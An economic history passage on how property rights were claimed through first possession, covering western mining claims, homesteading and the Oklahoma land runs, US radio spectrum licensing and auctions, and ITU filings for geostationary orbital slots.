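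Congress extended the system to surface gold in 1870 and consolidated it in the General Mining Law of 1872. That law still governs gold, silver, copper and other hard-rock minerals on federal land open to mining. Prospectors can acquire rights by discovering a deposit and staking a claim, and they owe no federal royalty on what they extract. Congress moved oil and gas to a leasing system in 1920. In 1993 it replaced the law's requirement of $100 worth of work a year with an annual fee for most claimants, and in 1994 it suspended new applications for full title.

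Libecap (2006), in *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, considers minerals the most successful case of settlers dividing the West's resources, because miners could fit the size of claims to local conditions. He credits the resulting security with encouraging exploration and investment. His argument fits the deep mines of Nevada better than the five-day tenure of Jackass Gulch.

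### Who could hold a claim

When Mason toured the goldfields in the summer of 1848, he was surprised to find almost no crime. Many later writers have also described the camps as orderly, but this order did not protect everyone in them.

Native Californians were among the first to mine the gold, usually for white employers who paid them in cloth, beads and food. When they began asking traders to weigh their gold, some traders used an extra-heavy weight they called a "digger ounce", after a common name for the local Native people. By the autumn of 1848, competition for Native workers had raised their pay to about $20 a day, roughly what white miners earned on average.

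Native people's usefulness as workers did not protect them or their land. McDowell writes in *We the Miners* that the majority in the camps allowed other Americans to massacre the local Native people. The state reimbursed miners for the cost of fighting them, which it classed as self-defence. When a miners' meeting voted each man a hundred feet of gulch, it was dividing up land where Native people had lived for generations. Miners divided up land in the Black Hills the same way in the 1870s, although a treaty had reserved it for the Lakota.

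The majority also drove foreign miners from the diggings, including Mexicans, Chileans and Chinese. In April 1850 California began charging every miner who was not a citizen $20 a month, and officials could evict those who did not pay. Merchants and newspaper editors objected, and the legislature repealed the tax in 1851 but introduced a new one of $3 a month the next year. Some camps wrote exclusion into their own rules. The Gold Hill code in Nevada barred Chinese people from holding any claim. Only eight of the 52 early Californian codes restricted foreigners, so most of the exclusion does not appear in the codes.

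Libecap links the miners' easy agreement to their similar backgrounds, with Americans and Europeans making up 75–90% of some camps. He contrasts these with the Sonoran camp, where large numbers of Mexicans and Americans failed to cooperate. But where miners had expelled foreigners, force had helped create this similarity. The expulsions also left more ground for those who remained.

Umbeck's theory explains this exclusion better than Zerbe and Anderson's does. If votes reflect who would win a fight, a group too small to win one has no assurance of getting a claim. Shared ideas of fairness can help explain how miners treated the people they accepted as equals, but not why the majority refused to extend the same rules to other miners.

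## Homesteading and the Oklahoma land runs

Californian miners made their own rules about what counted as a claim, but Congress made the rules for farmland. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, which stayed in force until 1986, settlers could get a free farm by living on it for five years. In most of the West, they arrived over months or years as land became worth farming. In much of Oklahoma, however, the government announced the hour at which a district would open, and people lined up at the border to race for land.

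### From entry to title

Government surveyors first divided the land into sections of one square mile, and officials then usually offered it at auction. Any land they didn't sell or reserve went to whoever first registered a plot at the local land office, as Allen and Leonard (2024) explain in *Late Homesteading*. A cash buyer paid $1.25 an acre and owned the plot immediately, while a homesteader paid only small fees but had to earn the title.

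Homesteaders had to be heads of families or at least 21 years old, and citizens or immigrants who had declared that they meant to become citizens. The Act excluded people who had fought against the Union. After swearing an affidavit, each homesteader could take up to 160 acres, a quarter of a section. They had to build a home, farm the land and live there for five years. Under the Act, whose text the National Archives reproduces, a settler who moved away or abandoned the plot for more than six months lost it to the government. Those who stayed five years "proved up" by showing that they had met the conditions, and received a patent, which gave them full ownership.

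A settler could get the patent early by paying the minimum price, $200 for a full plot, after a six-month wait. Congress raised the wait to fourteen months in 1891. More than a fifth of homesteaders between 1881 and 1904 bought their land this way.

Nobody would pay the cash price of $1.25 an acre for land worth less than that, so homesteaders raced only against one another for it. Cash buyers also competed for more valuable plots, so homesteading was most common on poorer land.

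### Successes, failures and fraud

The Homestead Act transferred about 270 million acres, a tenth of the land in the United States, to 1.6 million people, according to National Parks Traveler's *By the Numbers* (2011). How many people failed is less certain. The National Park Service's *Homesteading by the Numbers* says more than half of homesteaders earned title to their land, but an older National Park Service page gives about four million claims, which would mean only 40% succeeded. Bunk's *Land Acquisition and Dispossession* shows a similar proportion up to 1912, with 900,000 titles from 2.3 million claims, though the most recent claimants had not yet had five years to finish. Counts that leave out people who bought their land before the five years were up also make failure look more common than it was.

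Richard Edwards, Jacob Friefeld and Rebecca Wingo calculate that homesteaders had claimed 76 million acres by 1900, equal to a third of the 231 million acres of farmland added in seventeen western states since 1860. Their book, *Homesteading the Plains* (2017), is excerpted in Far Outliers' *Better Statistics on Homesteading* (2023). Historians once thought that homesteads played a minor part in settling the West, and an earlier estimate credited homesteaders with less than a sixth of new farms.

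The residence rule was a use condition, meant to stop people from holding claims only on paper, but officials could rarely check who lived on a remote plot. Whitney's course notes for *Economics 357* mention a trick called the "dollhouse". In the usual story, a claimant built a model house twelve inches by fourteen and then swore to having a "twelve by fourteen" dwelling. Early purchase allowed fraud on a larger scale. A timber or cattle company could pay people to file claims on neighbouring plots, buy them after six months and sign over the titles. Congress made this harder by lengthening the wait, and it kept the timber and mineral rights to most land homesteaded in the twentieth century.

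### The runs of 1889 and 1893

The Creeks and Seminoles ceded land in 1866 on the understanding that the government would settle other Native peoples and former slaves there. The government never assigned about two million acres in the middle, which became known as the Unassigned Lands. The Legal Genealogist (2019), in *When the Boomers met the Sooners*, writes that this land had been promised to Native Americans for "as long as grass grows or water runs". White campaigners called Boomers demanded that the government open it, and soldiers repeatedly removed those who moved in. In 1889 Congress paid the Creeks and Seminoles about $4.2 million for their remaining rights to this land and neighbouring districts.

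The Unassigned Lands had room for fewer than 12,000 farms of 160 acres. According to popular accounts, about 50,000 people raced for them on 22 April, or more than four for each farm, so two people could easily reach a plot together. HistoryNet tells of a young cowboy whose rival proposed to split a plot and keep the larger part. The cowboy, holding a rifle, offered him "a hundred and sixty acres or six feet" and kept the land.

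Large numbers of settlers, known as "Sooners", slipped into the district before noon and took some of the best plots, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The opening law barred anyone who entered early from claiming land, but a Sooner who hid in the grass could appear after noon and pretend to have ridden fast. It was also unclear whether people who were lawfully inside the district because they worked for the government or the railway could claim land.

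Alexander Smith, a railway worker, lived on the railway's right of way. Just after noon he moved his tent onto the land beside it and claimed a homestead there. Eddy Townsend, who had waited outside the district, claimed the same land. Their dispute went through the land office and the courts until 1893, almost four years after the run, when the US Supreme Court decided for Townsend. It held that anyone inside the district at noon had lost the right to a homestead there, even if he had come for a lawful reason.

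The government held two more runs in September 1891, on land it had bought from the Iowa, Sac and Fox, Potawatomi and Shawnee, and another in 1892. The largest was on 16 September 1893, in the Cherokee Outlet, a strip of about six million acres along the Kansas border. The Cherokee Nation had sold it to the government for about $8.6 million, or roughly $1.40 an acre. The usual estimate is that more than 100,000 people competed for some 40,000 plots. This time officials tried to keep out Sooners by making everyone register first at booths along the border. People came long distances to register, including twenty Chicago butchers who had lost their jobs in a strike and planned to open shops in the new towns.

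The crowds racing for farms were probably smaller than newspapers reported. Reporters mostly wrote from Guthrie, Oklahoma City and other town sites, where the competition was fiercest. In Guthrie alone, 38 companies tried to lay out a town on the first day. Few people paid cash for rural land, which suggests that good farms were not scarce. In the 1892 run, on Cheyenne and Arapaho land, settlers left about four-fifths of the 3.5 million acres unclaimed.

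### What the racing cost

*Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, by Allen and Leonard, treats speed as the price that settlers paid for land. A rider could reach better land first by buying a better horse, leaving belongings behind or risking a fall. Each rider gained by spending more on speed until the extra cost matched the extra value of the land it secured. If ten equally good riders had the same chance at a plot worth $500, each would be willing to spend up to $50. At $50 each, the ten riders together would spend as much as the plot was worth, and nine of them would get no land.

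Allen and Leonard tested this with the dates and locations of claims from five runs and a lottery. They found a link between speed and the land's value, which would have been weak if settlers had simply ridden until they found an empty plot. The link is good evidence that settlers used up some of the land's value in getting there first, though it does not by itself give the size of the loss. Bohanon and Coelho conclude from the Oklahoma openings that people used up "some, if not all" of the benefit of free land. The loss would be smaller with smaller crowds or large differences between riders.

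### A lottery and an auction

By 1901 the government wanted to stop using land runs. Ethan Allen Hitchcock, the Secretary of the Interior, called them "the old method of wild scramble" and complained of lawlessness and contested claims. For the next opening, on land that had belonged to the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and neighbouring tribes, officials drew names at random. According to HistoryNet, 135,416 people registered at El Reno and 29,000 at Fort Sill. There were about 13,000 homesteads, or one for every nearly thirteen applicants. The winners chose plots in the order their names were drawn.

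The lottery brought many more applicants. Trains carried people to El Reno, where more than 16,000 registered on a single day. If each applicant spent just $10 on travel and lodging, the total would have been about $1.6 million, or $126 for every homestead. A cash buyer could have bought 160 acres elsewhere for $200. Bohanon and Coelho find that runs and lotteries imposed different costs. This is plausible, because people in a run wasted horses and effort on speed, while lottery applicants who were not drawn had travelled for nothing. Applications by post would have cost far less, so requiring people to register in person gave up much of what a random draw could have saved.

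In 1906 the government turned to sealed bids for the Big Pasture, a large area of grazing land that it had kept out of the 1901 opening. By then it had distributed much of the best land in Oklahoma using the older methods.

### Waste, or a cheap way to hold land

The timing model predicts that free land will draw farmers too early. Anderson and Hill made this criticism of homesteading in *The Race for Property Rights*, and they had already blamed the people who wrote the rules in an earlier paper, *Establishing Property Rights in Energy* (1981). The earlier paper compares the Homestead Act with the claims clubs that settlers formed on land the government had not yet opened. The clubs registered claims and settled disputes, generally without limiting acreage or requiring needless improvements, and some did not require residence. Club members had good reason to avoid waste because they kept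 whatever they saved, while Congress had no such stake.

In Anderson and Hill's account, the result was two kinds of waste. Plots were too small for much of the West, so too many people lived on the land. To satisfy the law, settlers also planted trees, dug irrigation works that could never be profitable, and ploughed land better suited to grazing. Libecap adds that bad initial allocations were hard to correct. Some of the damage may have lasted. In *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence*, Allen and Leonard (2021) used satellite data to compare homesteaded land with land bought between 1862 and 1940, and found that homesteading had a negative effect on modern land use. Neither land quality nor differences between the settlers explained the effect.

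The comparison with claims clubs is not entirely fair, though, because their members benefited partly at the expense of others. Whitney notes that where the government tried to auction land, squatters scared off rival bidders and bought it at the minimum price. To make auctions work in practice, the government would have needed officials who could protect winning bidders from armed neighbours, and in much of the West it did not have them.

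Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, starts from this weakness and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the government gave away land to get premature settlement. The United States claimed land that Native nations held or that rival powers might take, and defending it with soldiers was expensive. Settlers who lived on the land would defend their own farms, and a rush brought many of them to the same place quickly. On this view, the rules that look wasteful helped defend the land, because small plots packed in more people and the residence rule kept out buyers who would have stayed in the East.

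Allen (2019), in *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire*, extends the argument to the railways. Congress passed the Homestead Act and the first land grant for a transcontinental railway in the same year, and Allen argues that quick occupation by homesteaders and railways made federal ownership real enough for the government to sell other land later. An earlier version, *Giving Away an Empire*, calls this a "second-best strategy", which fairly sums up the disagreement with Anderson and Hill. They show that homesteading was wasteful compared with secure private ownership under rules designed to keep costs down, whereas Allen compares it with sending the army.

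Allen's comparison seems more realistic for the years of armed conflict. But Native peoples lost the land whether soldiers or farmers took it, and a method that made taking land cheaper for the government could encourage it to take more.

### Settling land that tribes might win back

After 1890, nobody was seriously contesting American control of the West by force, so a need to hold off armed rivals cannot explain why homesteading continued so long. In the sixteen western states that Allen and Leonard studied for *Late Homesteading*, 63% of the 1.27 million homesteads date from after 1895, and by the early 1930s the government was issuing more than twenty homestead patents for every cash sale. It could have held the land until buyers would pay for it. Allen and Leonard think the government continued homesteading because it feared that tribes might go to court and win back land it had taken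 from them illegally.

To test this, they went through the historical record of several hundred land cessions. They classed a cession as "ceded" if the tribe had received something in return and there was no sign of duress, open opposition or later changes that the government imposed. They classed it as "taken" if, for example, the government had acted alone or had never ratified the treaty. They then located each land patent to within a square mile and compared the two kinds of land, allowing for soil, terrain and distance to streams and railways. In every comparison, late homesteads were more common on taken land:

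| Comparison | Late homesteads as a share of the sample | Difference on taken land |
|---|---|---|
| Late homesteads with all other claims | 43.6% | +18.5 percentage points |
| Late homesteads with late cash sales | 77.9% | +8.4 percentage points |
| Late homesteads with early homesteads | 68.4% | +21.0 percentage points |

Immigration and new federal irrigation projects did not explain the pattern. When Allen and Leonard controlled for both at once, the effect of taken land became smaller and only marginally significant, but they attributed this mostly to counties dropping out of the sample.

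The figures show where late homesteading happened more clearly than why. If doubtful title pushed the value of land below $1.25 an acre, cash buyers would stay away and homesteaders would get it, even if no official had planned this. Allen and Leonard accept that this happened, but argue that the government also wanted the result. Their best evidence is a rule for the "surplus" land left after officials had divided a reservation into individual plots for tribal members. The government had to sell this land to compensate the tribe, so it could not give the land away as homesteads, but it still required buyers to live there.

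They also point to the Enlarged Homestead Act of 1909, which allowed 320-acre farms on dry land that officials selected. In Montana, 84% of the selected land was taken land. That would be strong evidence of a plan only if taken land made up a much smaller share of all the state's dry land.

Settlers moved onto the land distributed in the 1901 lottery while a lawsuit over it was still pending. In the early 1890s, a federal commission led by David Jerome tried to get the Kiowa and other tribes to give up most of their reservation. When the tribes refused, the commissioners returned to Washington with an altered agreement that contained counterfeit signatures. Even with those, it was 21 to 91 signatures short of the required three-quarters of adult men. Congress approved it anyway in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop it with help from the Indian Rights Association, a campaign group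 that expected to win. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1903, after settlers had been on the land for more than a year.

Allen and Leonard argue that a court victory would have come too late to return the land. Once it had farms, roads and towns, a court would at most have ordered the government to pay for it, turning the taking into a forced sale. The Supreme Court later gave weight to settlement in *Solem v Bartlett* (1984), accepting that a reservation could in effect have shrunk where settlers had "flooded" the part opened to them. Courts have sometimes agreed with tribes that a reservation still exists, as in *McGirt v Oklahoma* (2020), but that ruling did not return the farms to the Creeks.

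## Radio spectrum from open use to auctions

The American airwaves opened by accident, unlike Oklahoma's land in 1889, for which President Harrison set the date and hour. A court found that the government's system for assigning frequencies had no legal basis, and for seven months from July 1926 stations chose their own. Economists and historians still disagree about whether those months discredit first possession or only show what happens when nobody enforces it.

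### Interference

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals. If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency at the same time, listeners may hear neither properly. Community Networks' *Wireless Commons Part 1* gives the example of a car radio that switches between news, music and static as the driver passes from one station's area to another's.

Interference can make a frequency worthless for a time, but using a frequency does not wear it out. A crowded frequency is clear again as soon as one of the stations stops, whereas an overfished sea may need years to recover. The economist Ronald Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, compared interference to growing wheat on a plot of land while using it as a car park.

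The amount of usable spectrum depends partly on technology and government decisions, within an outer limit set by physics. The economic historian Aitken calls scarcity in radio "an elusive concept." In 1927, American broadcasters had only about one megahertz to share, though the equipment of the day could have reached at least 60 megahertz, according to Hazlett's *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990).

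### Licences that officials could not refuse

The US Navy at first took the whole spectrum for military use. Private telegraph operators pressed for access, and the Radio Act of 1912 required the Secretary of Commerce to license them. A licence cost nothing and gave no exclusive right to a frequency. Hazlett likens it to free membership of a club whose members could use the entire band.

This caused little trouble while operators only sent messages from one point to another. Regular broadcasting began on 2 November 1920, when KDKA in Pittsburgh announced the presidential election results. The country had 28 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. At first the Commerce Department put them all on one frequency, so neighbouring stations had to take turns.

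As the airwaves filled up, the secretary, Herbert Hoover, began refusing licences. Intercity Radio had run a wireless telegraph service from New York since January 1920. Its last licence expired in November 1921, and Hoover would not issue another, according to Van Orsdel's opinion in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923). The appeals court ruled that he had to grant one. According to a case brief on *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, the court relied partly on the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, who had called the issuing of licences "compulsory". But it let Hoover choose the wavelength and hours that would cause the least interference.

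In 1923 Hoover used his remaining power to spread the stations over about 70 channels, and he gave the clearest ones to large broadcasters such as AT&T and RCA. He also imposed a use condition by revoking the licences of stations that did not broadcast regularly. When the new channels filled up, he stopped processing most applications, despite the Intercity ruling.

Newcomers could still buy a station, and the department would let them take over its licence. The Chicago Tribune bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. In January 1926 the department told the Chicago Federation of Labor, which wanted a free licence, that no frequencies were left. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union testified that buying one would cost the federation $250,000. That September, RCA paid AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF, including $800,000 for its frequency.

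Broadcasters, like the Californian miners, developed their own customs. Chicago stations all went silent on a set night so that listeners could hear distant ones. Two Washington stations, WRC and WCAP, agreed how to divide the hours on their shared wavelength, and WRC eventually bought WCAP's time.

### The rush of 1926

Zenith, a Chicago radio company, challenged the system by broadcasting on a wavelength that Hoover had not assigned to it. In April 1926, a federal district court in Illinois ruled in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* that Hoover had no power to assign wavelengths or hours. This contradicted the Intercity ruling. Instead of appealing, Hoover asked the acting attorney general, William Donovan, for an opinion, and on 8 July Donovan sided with the Illinois court. Stations still needed a licence, but Hoover had to give one to every applicant, and licensed stations could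 choose their own frequency, power, location and hours.

By December about 75 new stations had come on the air and about as many existing ones had changed frequency, according to a magazine report that Hazlett quotes. Established broadcasters called these stations "pirates" and "wave jumpers". A station now had no official protection against rivals on its frequency, which gave it a reason to raise its power and drown them out. The number of newcomers alone does not explain the trouble, because the total had risen by 97 in May 1922 alone, when officials were still telling stations where to broadcast.

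One of the established stations was the Chicago Tribune's WGN, which broadcast at 990 kilocycles (now called kilohertz). In September another Chicago station, owned by Oak Leaves Broadcasting, moved to within 40 kilocycles of it, and the Tribune sued in a county court. Oak Leaves replied that 40 kilocycles was enough separation and blamed any remaining interference on listeners' poor receivers. It also argued that federal law left a state court no authority over the dispute.

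In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson sided with the Tribune. He reasoned that a business can acquire a right to its trade name by using it until the public recognises it, and that WGN had done much the same with its wavelength by spending money on the station and teaching listeners where to find it. In November he wrote that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from WGN until a final hearing.

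Wilson cited riparian rights to support his rule, but it was closer to Colorado's prior appropriation because it ranked users by date and did not make them share. A station claimed a frequency by broadcasting regularly enough to build an audience. Anyone with a receiver could hear that the frequency was in use, so rivals had the clear notice that Rose considers central to possession.

In December Congress passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to sign away any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act of 23 February 1927 created the five-member Federal Radio Commission to grant temporary licences that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over its work in 1934.

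In practice, the new commission kept much of the first-possession system. It sent stations back to the frequencies Hoover had assigned them, and when applicants were otherwise equal, it preferred the one with the longest record of continuous service. It also adopted Wilson's spacing of 50 kilocycles between stations in the same city. But it declined to renew 83 licences in July 1927 and gave many educational stations only part-time assignments. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

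### The argument over what went wrong

In its first report, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) told Congress that conditions had become "almost hopelessly involved" after July 1926. In 1943, the Supreme Court used this history to make a general case for government control. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the spectrum could not accommodate everyone who wanted to use it, so radio needed regulation as much as cars needed traffic control.

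Coase replied that almost every resource is scarce, and that prices usually determine who gets it. He blamed the chaos on a lack of property rights. If the government defined and sold exclusive rights, the buyers could later trade them, much as WRC and WCAP had traded hours. He thought lawmakers had chosen regulation by mistake, because nobody had seriously considered using prices.

Hazlett agrees with Coase's economics but disputes his history, showing that lawmakers knew about the alternative and rejected it. Representative Wallace White, who wrote one of the bills behind the 1927 act, explained that without legislation the courts would inevitably give the better right to the earlier user. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the other, expected interference to be "righted as a matter of business" and worried more about keeping the air under government control.

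Hazlett thinks established broadcasters and politicians struck a bargain. A first-possession rule would have let new competitors claim empty frequencies. Under licensing, the established stations kept their places without paying and gained protection from newcomers, while Congress gained influence over what they broadcast. At a conference in 1925, when interference was not yet a serious problem, broadcasters called for a limit on licences and voted against widening the band. Hazlett also suspects Hoover of allowing the confusion of 1926 to continue so that Congress would act. Hoover had said he would welcome a test case, and that year he did not hold his usual conference, where the industry might have agreed on a truce.

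The best answer to this account is Moss and Fein's *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003). They accept that lawmakers understood property rights, but argue that lawmakers rejected them to stop a few owners from controlling political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas warned in 1926 that competitors could start new newspapers if one company bought all the existing ones, but could not start new radio stations once the frequencies had run out. Senator James Couzens feared that one buyer could take over all the stations in a district. Congress also barred foreigners from holding licences. Established broadcasters had little reason to want this ban, because it left fewer potential buyers for their stations.

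Moss and Fein compare frequencies to votes. Most people would object to a market in votes, even though it would pass them to the people who would pay most for them. This is a good reason for not making frequencies freely tradable property, but it does not explain why the commission refused to widen the band in April 1927, since more frequencies would have made room for more voices. The commission cited the inconvenience to listeners, who would have needed new sets to hear the added stations. Hazlett answers that anyone content with the old stations could have kept the old set. On this point his explanation seems stronger.

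Hazlett may overstate the importance of the Oak Leaves ruling, however. Moss and Fein cite Charlotte Twight's objection that Congress had begun moving towards a new law months earlier. The ruling was also only a temporary order from a county court. AM signals can travel hundreds of miles at night, so one frequency could have produced rival claims in several states. In *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s* (2023), Charles Jackson argues from the way signals travelled and the limits of the equipment that private rights would have given cities more radio service but left rural areas with much less.

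The events of 1926 are poor evidence against first possession, because the confusion began after Hoover stopped protecting earlier users that summer. The courts had only begun to protect them again when Congress intervened. The episode suggests that a claim to a frequency is worth little unless some authority can enforce it wherever the signal reaches.

### Hearings and lotteries

From 1927, applicants for the same licence competed in a comparative hearing, where officials ranked them by how well each would serve the public interest. The winner paid nothing for the frequency but could later sell it with the station. Hazlett cites estimates that in 1975 the licences of 492 television stations on the main VHF band produced $847 million a year in economic rent, at 1985 prices. That is about $1.7 million per station, which gave applicants good reason to spend heavily on lawyers and political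 influence.

The process could also be very slow. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) blames regulators for holding back FM radio for decades after its invention in the 1930s, and mobile phone networks, designed during the Second World War, until the 1980s. Much of that delay came before any hearing, while officials decided what each band could be used for, so a better way of choosing between applicants would not have removed that part.

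The FCC received far more applications for mobile phone licences than it could handle through hearings. It had divided the country into 734 markets, with two licences in each, and used hearings for the first 30 markets between 1982 and 1984. At that pace, the rest would have taken decades. Congress had allowed the FCC to use lotteries instead but had refused its request to hold auctions (Hazlett 1998, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*).

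The FCC awarded the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989. Each citizen could enter once per market, but had to show that they had the money and technical skill to run a phone network. Firms known as "application mills" prepared the engineering plans and financial documents for people who had never run a phone network. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 284 per licence, compared with nearly thirteen applicants per homestead in the Oklahoma lottery of 1901.

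Hazlett puts the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. He estimates that the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away. The entrants therefore spent less in total than the licences were worth, whereas in the simplest model of a lottery they would have spent the full value. Much of that value went to the winners, who could resell their licences to phone companies in an active market. When they did, the lottery had decided only who received the money from the sale, and the sale determined the final operator.

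### Auctions

Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctioning frequencies in 1951, eight years before Coase did. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist at the FCC, dismissed the idea as something economists "amuse themselves" with. Coase later said Smythe's reply was so feeble it convinced him Herzel was right. The FCC tried charging licence fees in the 1970s, but the courts made it refund the money because Congress had not authorised the fees. Congress finally approved auctions in 1993, partly to raise revenue.

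Bidding began on 25 July 1994 with ten nationwide licences for services such as paging. It took 47 rounds over five days and raised $617 million. By April 1996 winning bids in all FCC auctions had passed $20 billion. The results varied enormously:

| Licences sold | Bidding ended | Number | Winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide paging and messaging | July 1994 | 10 | $617 million |
| Regional mobile phone (A and B blocks) | March 1995 | 99 | $7.02 billion |
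| Local mobile phone (C block) | May 1996 | 493 | $9.27 billion, after $874 million in defaults |
| Local mobile phone (D, E and F blocks) | January 1997 | 1,479 | $2.52 billion |
| General wireless services | April 1997 | 128 | $13.6 million |

The FCC did not always collect what winners bid. In the C-block auction, it let firms that qualified as small businesses pay on generous credit terms. Some winners then declared bankruptcy, and the FCC relaxed its payment schedules to prevent more defaults. A bidder who has to pay little at first can hold a licence much like a paper claim, keeping it if its value rises and giving it up if it falls.

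Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, use a rule of thumb to estimate that auctions have saved the United States about $17 billion in economic losses. This estimate depends heavily on how wasteful hearings and lotteries would have been if they had continued. The lottery figures at least show that there was a lot of waste before auctions replaced them.

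The 1993 law exempted ordinary radio and television stations and renewals of existing licences from auctions. Hazlett sees this as support for his theory, because politicians kept the old system where they most wanted influence over content. But Moss and Fein's account also predicts special treatment for broadcasting, so the exemption does not show which account is right. Because of the exemptions, auctions applied mainly to newly released frequencies. Earlier holders kept theirs, and the government later paid some television stations to give theirs up.

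Releasing new frequencies now often means moving existing users. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants the government to free underused spectrum more quickly, including bands that federal agencies hold. Congress slowed the process by letting the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapse in March 2023. In December 2024 it authorised one auction of mobile licences in the AWS-3 band that had gone unsold or that bidders had not fully paid for. The FCC scheduled that auction for June 2026. In July 2025 Congress restored the general authority until September 2034 and told the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz of the upper C-band by July 2027. Satellite companies use that band to deliver television programmes, so the FCC must make room in it before the winning bidders can use their licences.

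## Orbital slots and satellite filings

Congress could let the FCC auction American frequencies because the United States controls their use on its own territory. The Outer Space Treaty bars any country from making space its territory, so no government has that power over orbits. Countries claim orbital slots by filing with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications, and the earlier filing generally has priority.

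### The ring above the equator

The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on its distance from the Earth's centre. For a circular orbit, r³ = GMT²/4π², where r is that distance, T is the time for one circuit, G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass. The Earth turns once every 23 hours and 56 minutes relative to the stars. A satellite that takes the same time must be 42,164 km from the Earth's centre, or 35,786 km above the equator.

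A satellite that orbits eastward directly over the equator at the same rate as the Earth turns appears to stay fixed in the sky, so a household dish can point at it permanently. This is possible in only one ring around the Earth, called the geostationary orbit.

The ring is about 265,000 km long and has plenty of physical room for satellites, but interference limits how close together they can be. The width of a dish's beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. A 60 cm dish receiving at 12 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 2.5 cm, has a beam about 3 degrees wide. If two satellites less than 3 degrees apart send different programmes to the same area on the same frequency, the dish picks up both.

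Larger dishes have narrower beams, so satellites can sit closer together. In 1983 the FCC settled on a spacing of 2 degrees for American satellites in the main commercial bands. At that spacing the geostationary ring would hold 180 positions, nearly 1,500 km apart. Satellites that use different frequencies or serve different regions can sit much closer, so the number of slots is not fixed. But a country can use only the part of the ring above its horizon.

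### Claiming by filing

Only governments can file with the ITU, so a company that wants an orbital position must persuade a government to file for it. Governments used to send an advance notice describing the planned network, followed by a request for coordination. A 2015 conference dropped the separate notice for networks that need coordination, and the date the ITU receives the request now determines a network's place in the queue.

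The ITU publishes the request and identifies the earlier networks that the new one might disturb. For geostationary satellites, the usual test is whether the new network would raise the noise in another by more than 6%. If so, the later filer has to negotiate, and may have to move its satellite, lower its power or give up some frequencies. Once the governments agree, the ITU records the network in its master register, and later networks must protect it from interference.

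To meet the use condition, the government must have a satellite in position within seven years of the filing. The satellite must be able to transmit on the frequencies the government claimed, and it must stay in position for 90 days. Otherwise the ITU cancels the filing.

Suppose one country files for an orbital position in January 2020 and a second files for a neighbouring one a year later. Even if the second has a finished satellite and the first has only a design, the second must still seek the first's agreement until January 2027. A government can therefore hold a place in the queue for years without building anything, whereas a homesteader had to live on his plot to keep it.

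### The equatorial claim and Tonga's leases

Countries without rockets or satellites objected that this system gave the best positions to those already rich. In December 1976 a group of equatorial states, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, issued the Bogotá Declaration. They claimed the stretches of the ring above their land as national territory, and said that anyone placing a satellite there needed their permission. They argued that the ring was a natural resource of the countries below because it exists due to the Earth's gravity, and that no treaty had defined where outer space begins.

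The gravity argument is too broad, since gravity holds every satellite in orbit, including those that pass over every country in turn. Other states rejected the claim, and the equatorial states could not enforce it. Yet the protest had some effect on the rules. In 1982 ITU members amended their treaty to require that sharing of the orbit take account of developing countries' needs and "the geographical situation of particular countries".

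Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, instead used the existing filing system. From 1988 it filed for 16 positions over the Pacific, far more than it could use, and a company called Tongasat set out to lease them to foreign operators. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that then ran most international satellite links, accused Tonga of speculating. Under pressure, Tonga reduced its claim to six positions. An American company, Rimsat, leased some of them for Russian-built satellites.

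In 1993 Indonesia put a satellite in one of Tonga's orbital positions. The ITU had no way to force its removal, so the two countries had to negotiate a settlement.

Tonga had broken no rule, and larger countries also filed for more than they needed. Its leases passed positions to companies that wanted to use them, much as the winners of the FCC's mobile phone lotteries sold their licences to phone companies. The harm came from so many countries filing for too much at once. Engineers called networks that existed only as filings "paper satellites". By about 2000 more than a thousand requests were waiting at the ITU. An operator that really planned to launch a satellite could wait years for the agency to examine its request, and it also had to coordinate with earlier networks that would probably never be launched.

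### Four repairs

ITU conferences in 1985 and 1988 responded to the complaint about fairness by reserving orbital positions for member countries. Under the 1988 plan, every member country received at least one geostationary position covering its territory, in 800 megahertz of spectrum set aside for the purpose, and could keep it without launching a satellite. Many countries could not afford a satellite, so their positions stayed empty. Other networks also crowded around some reserved positions. In 2019 the ITU let countries whose reserved broadcasting positions had deteriorated apply for replacements ahead of other applicants.

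From 1997, a separate rule against paper satellites required governments to name the satellite's manufacturer and the launch company, with contract dates and delivery windows. This due-diligence rule had little force at first, because governments could wait until near the end of the time limit to supply the details, and the ITU largely took them on trust. Operators also learned to keep several claims alive by moving one satellite from position to position. The ITU added the 90-day requirement in 2012, and since 2015 governments have had to disclose whether a satellite was recently used to hold another position.

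Around the same time, the ITU began charging fees to recover the cost of processing filings. The fee for a geostationary network can reach tens of thousands of Swiss francs, and the ITU can cancel a filing if nobody pays. The backlog shrank during the 2000s, but the agency had also sped up its own work, so the fees do not explain all of the decline. Because they are based on processing costs, the fees bear little relation to the value of a good orbital position.

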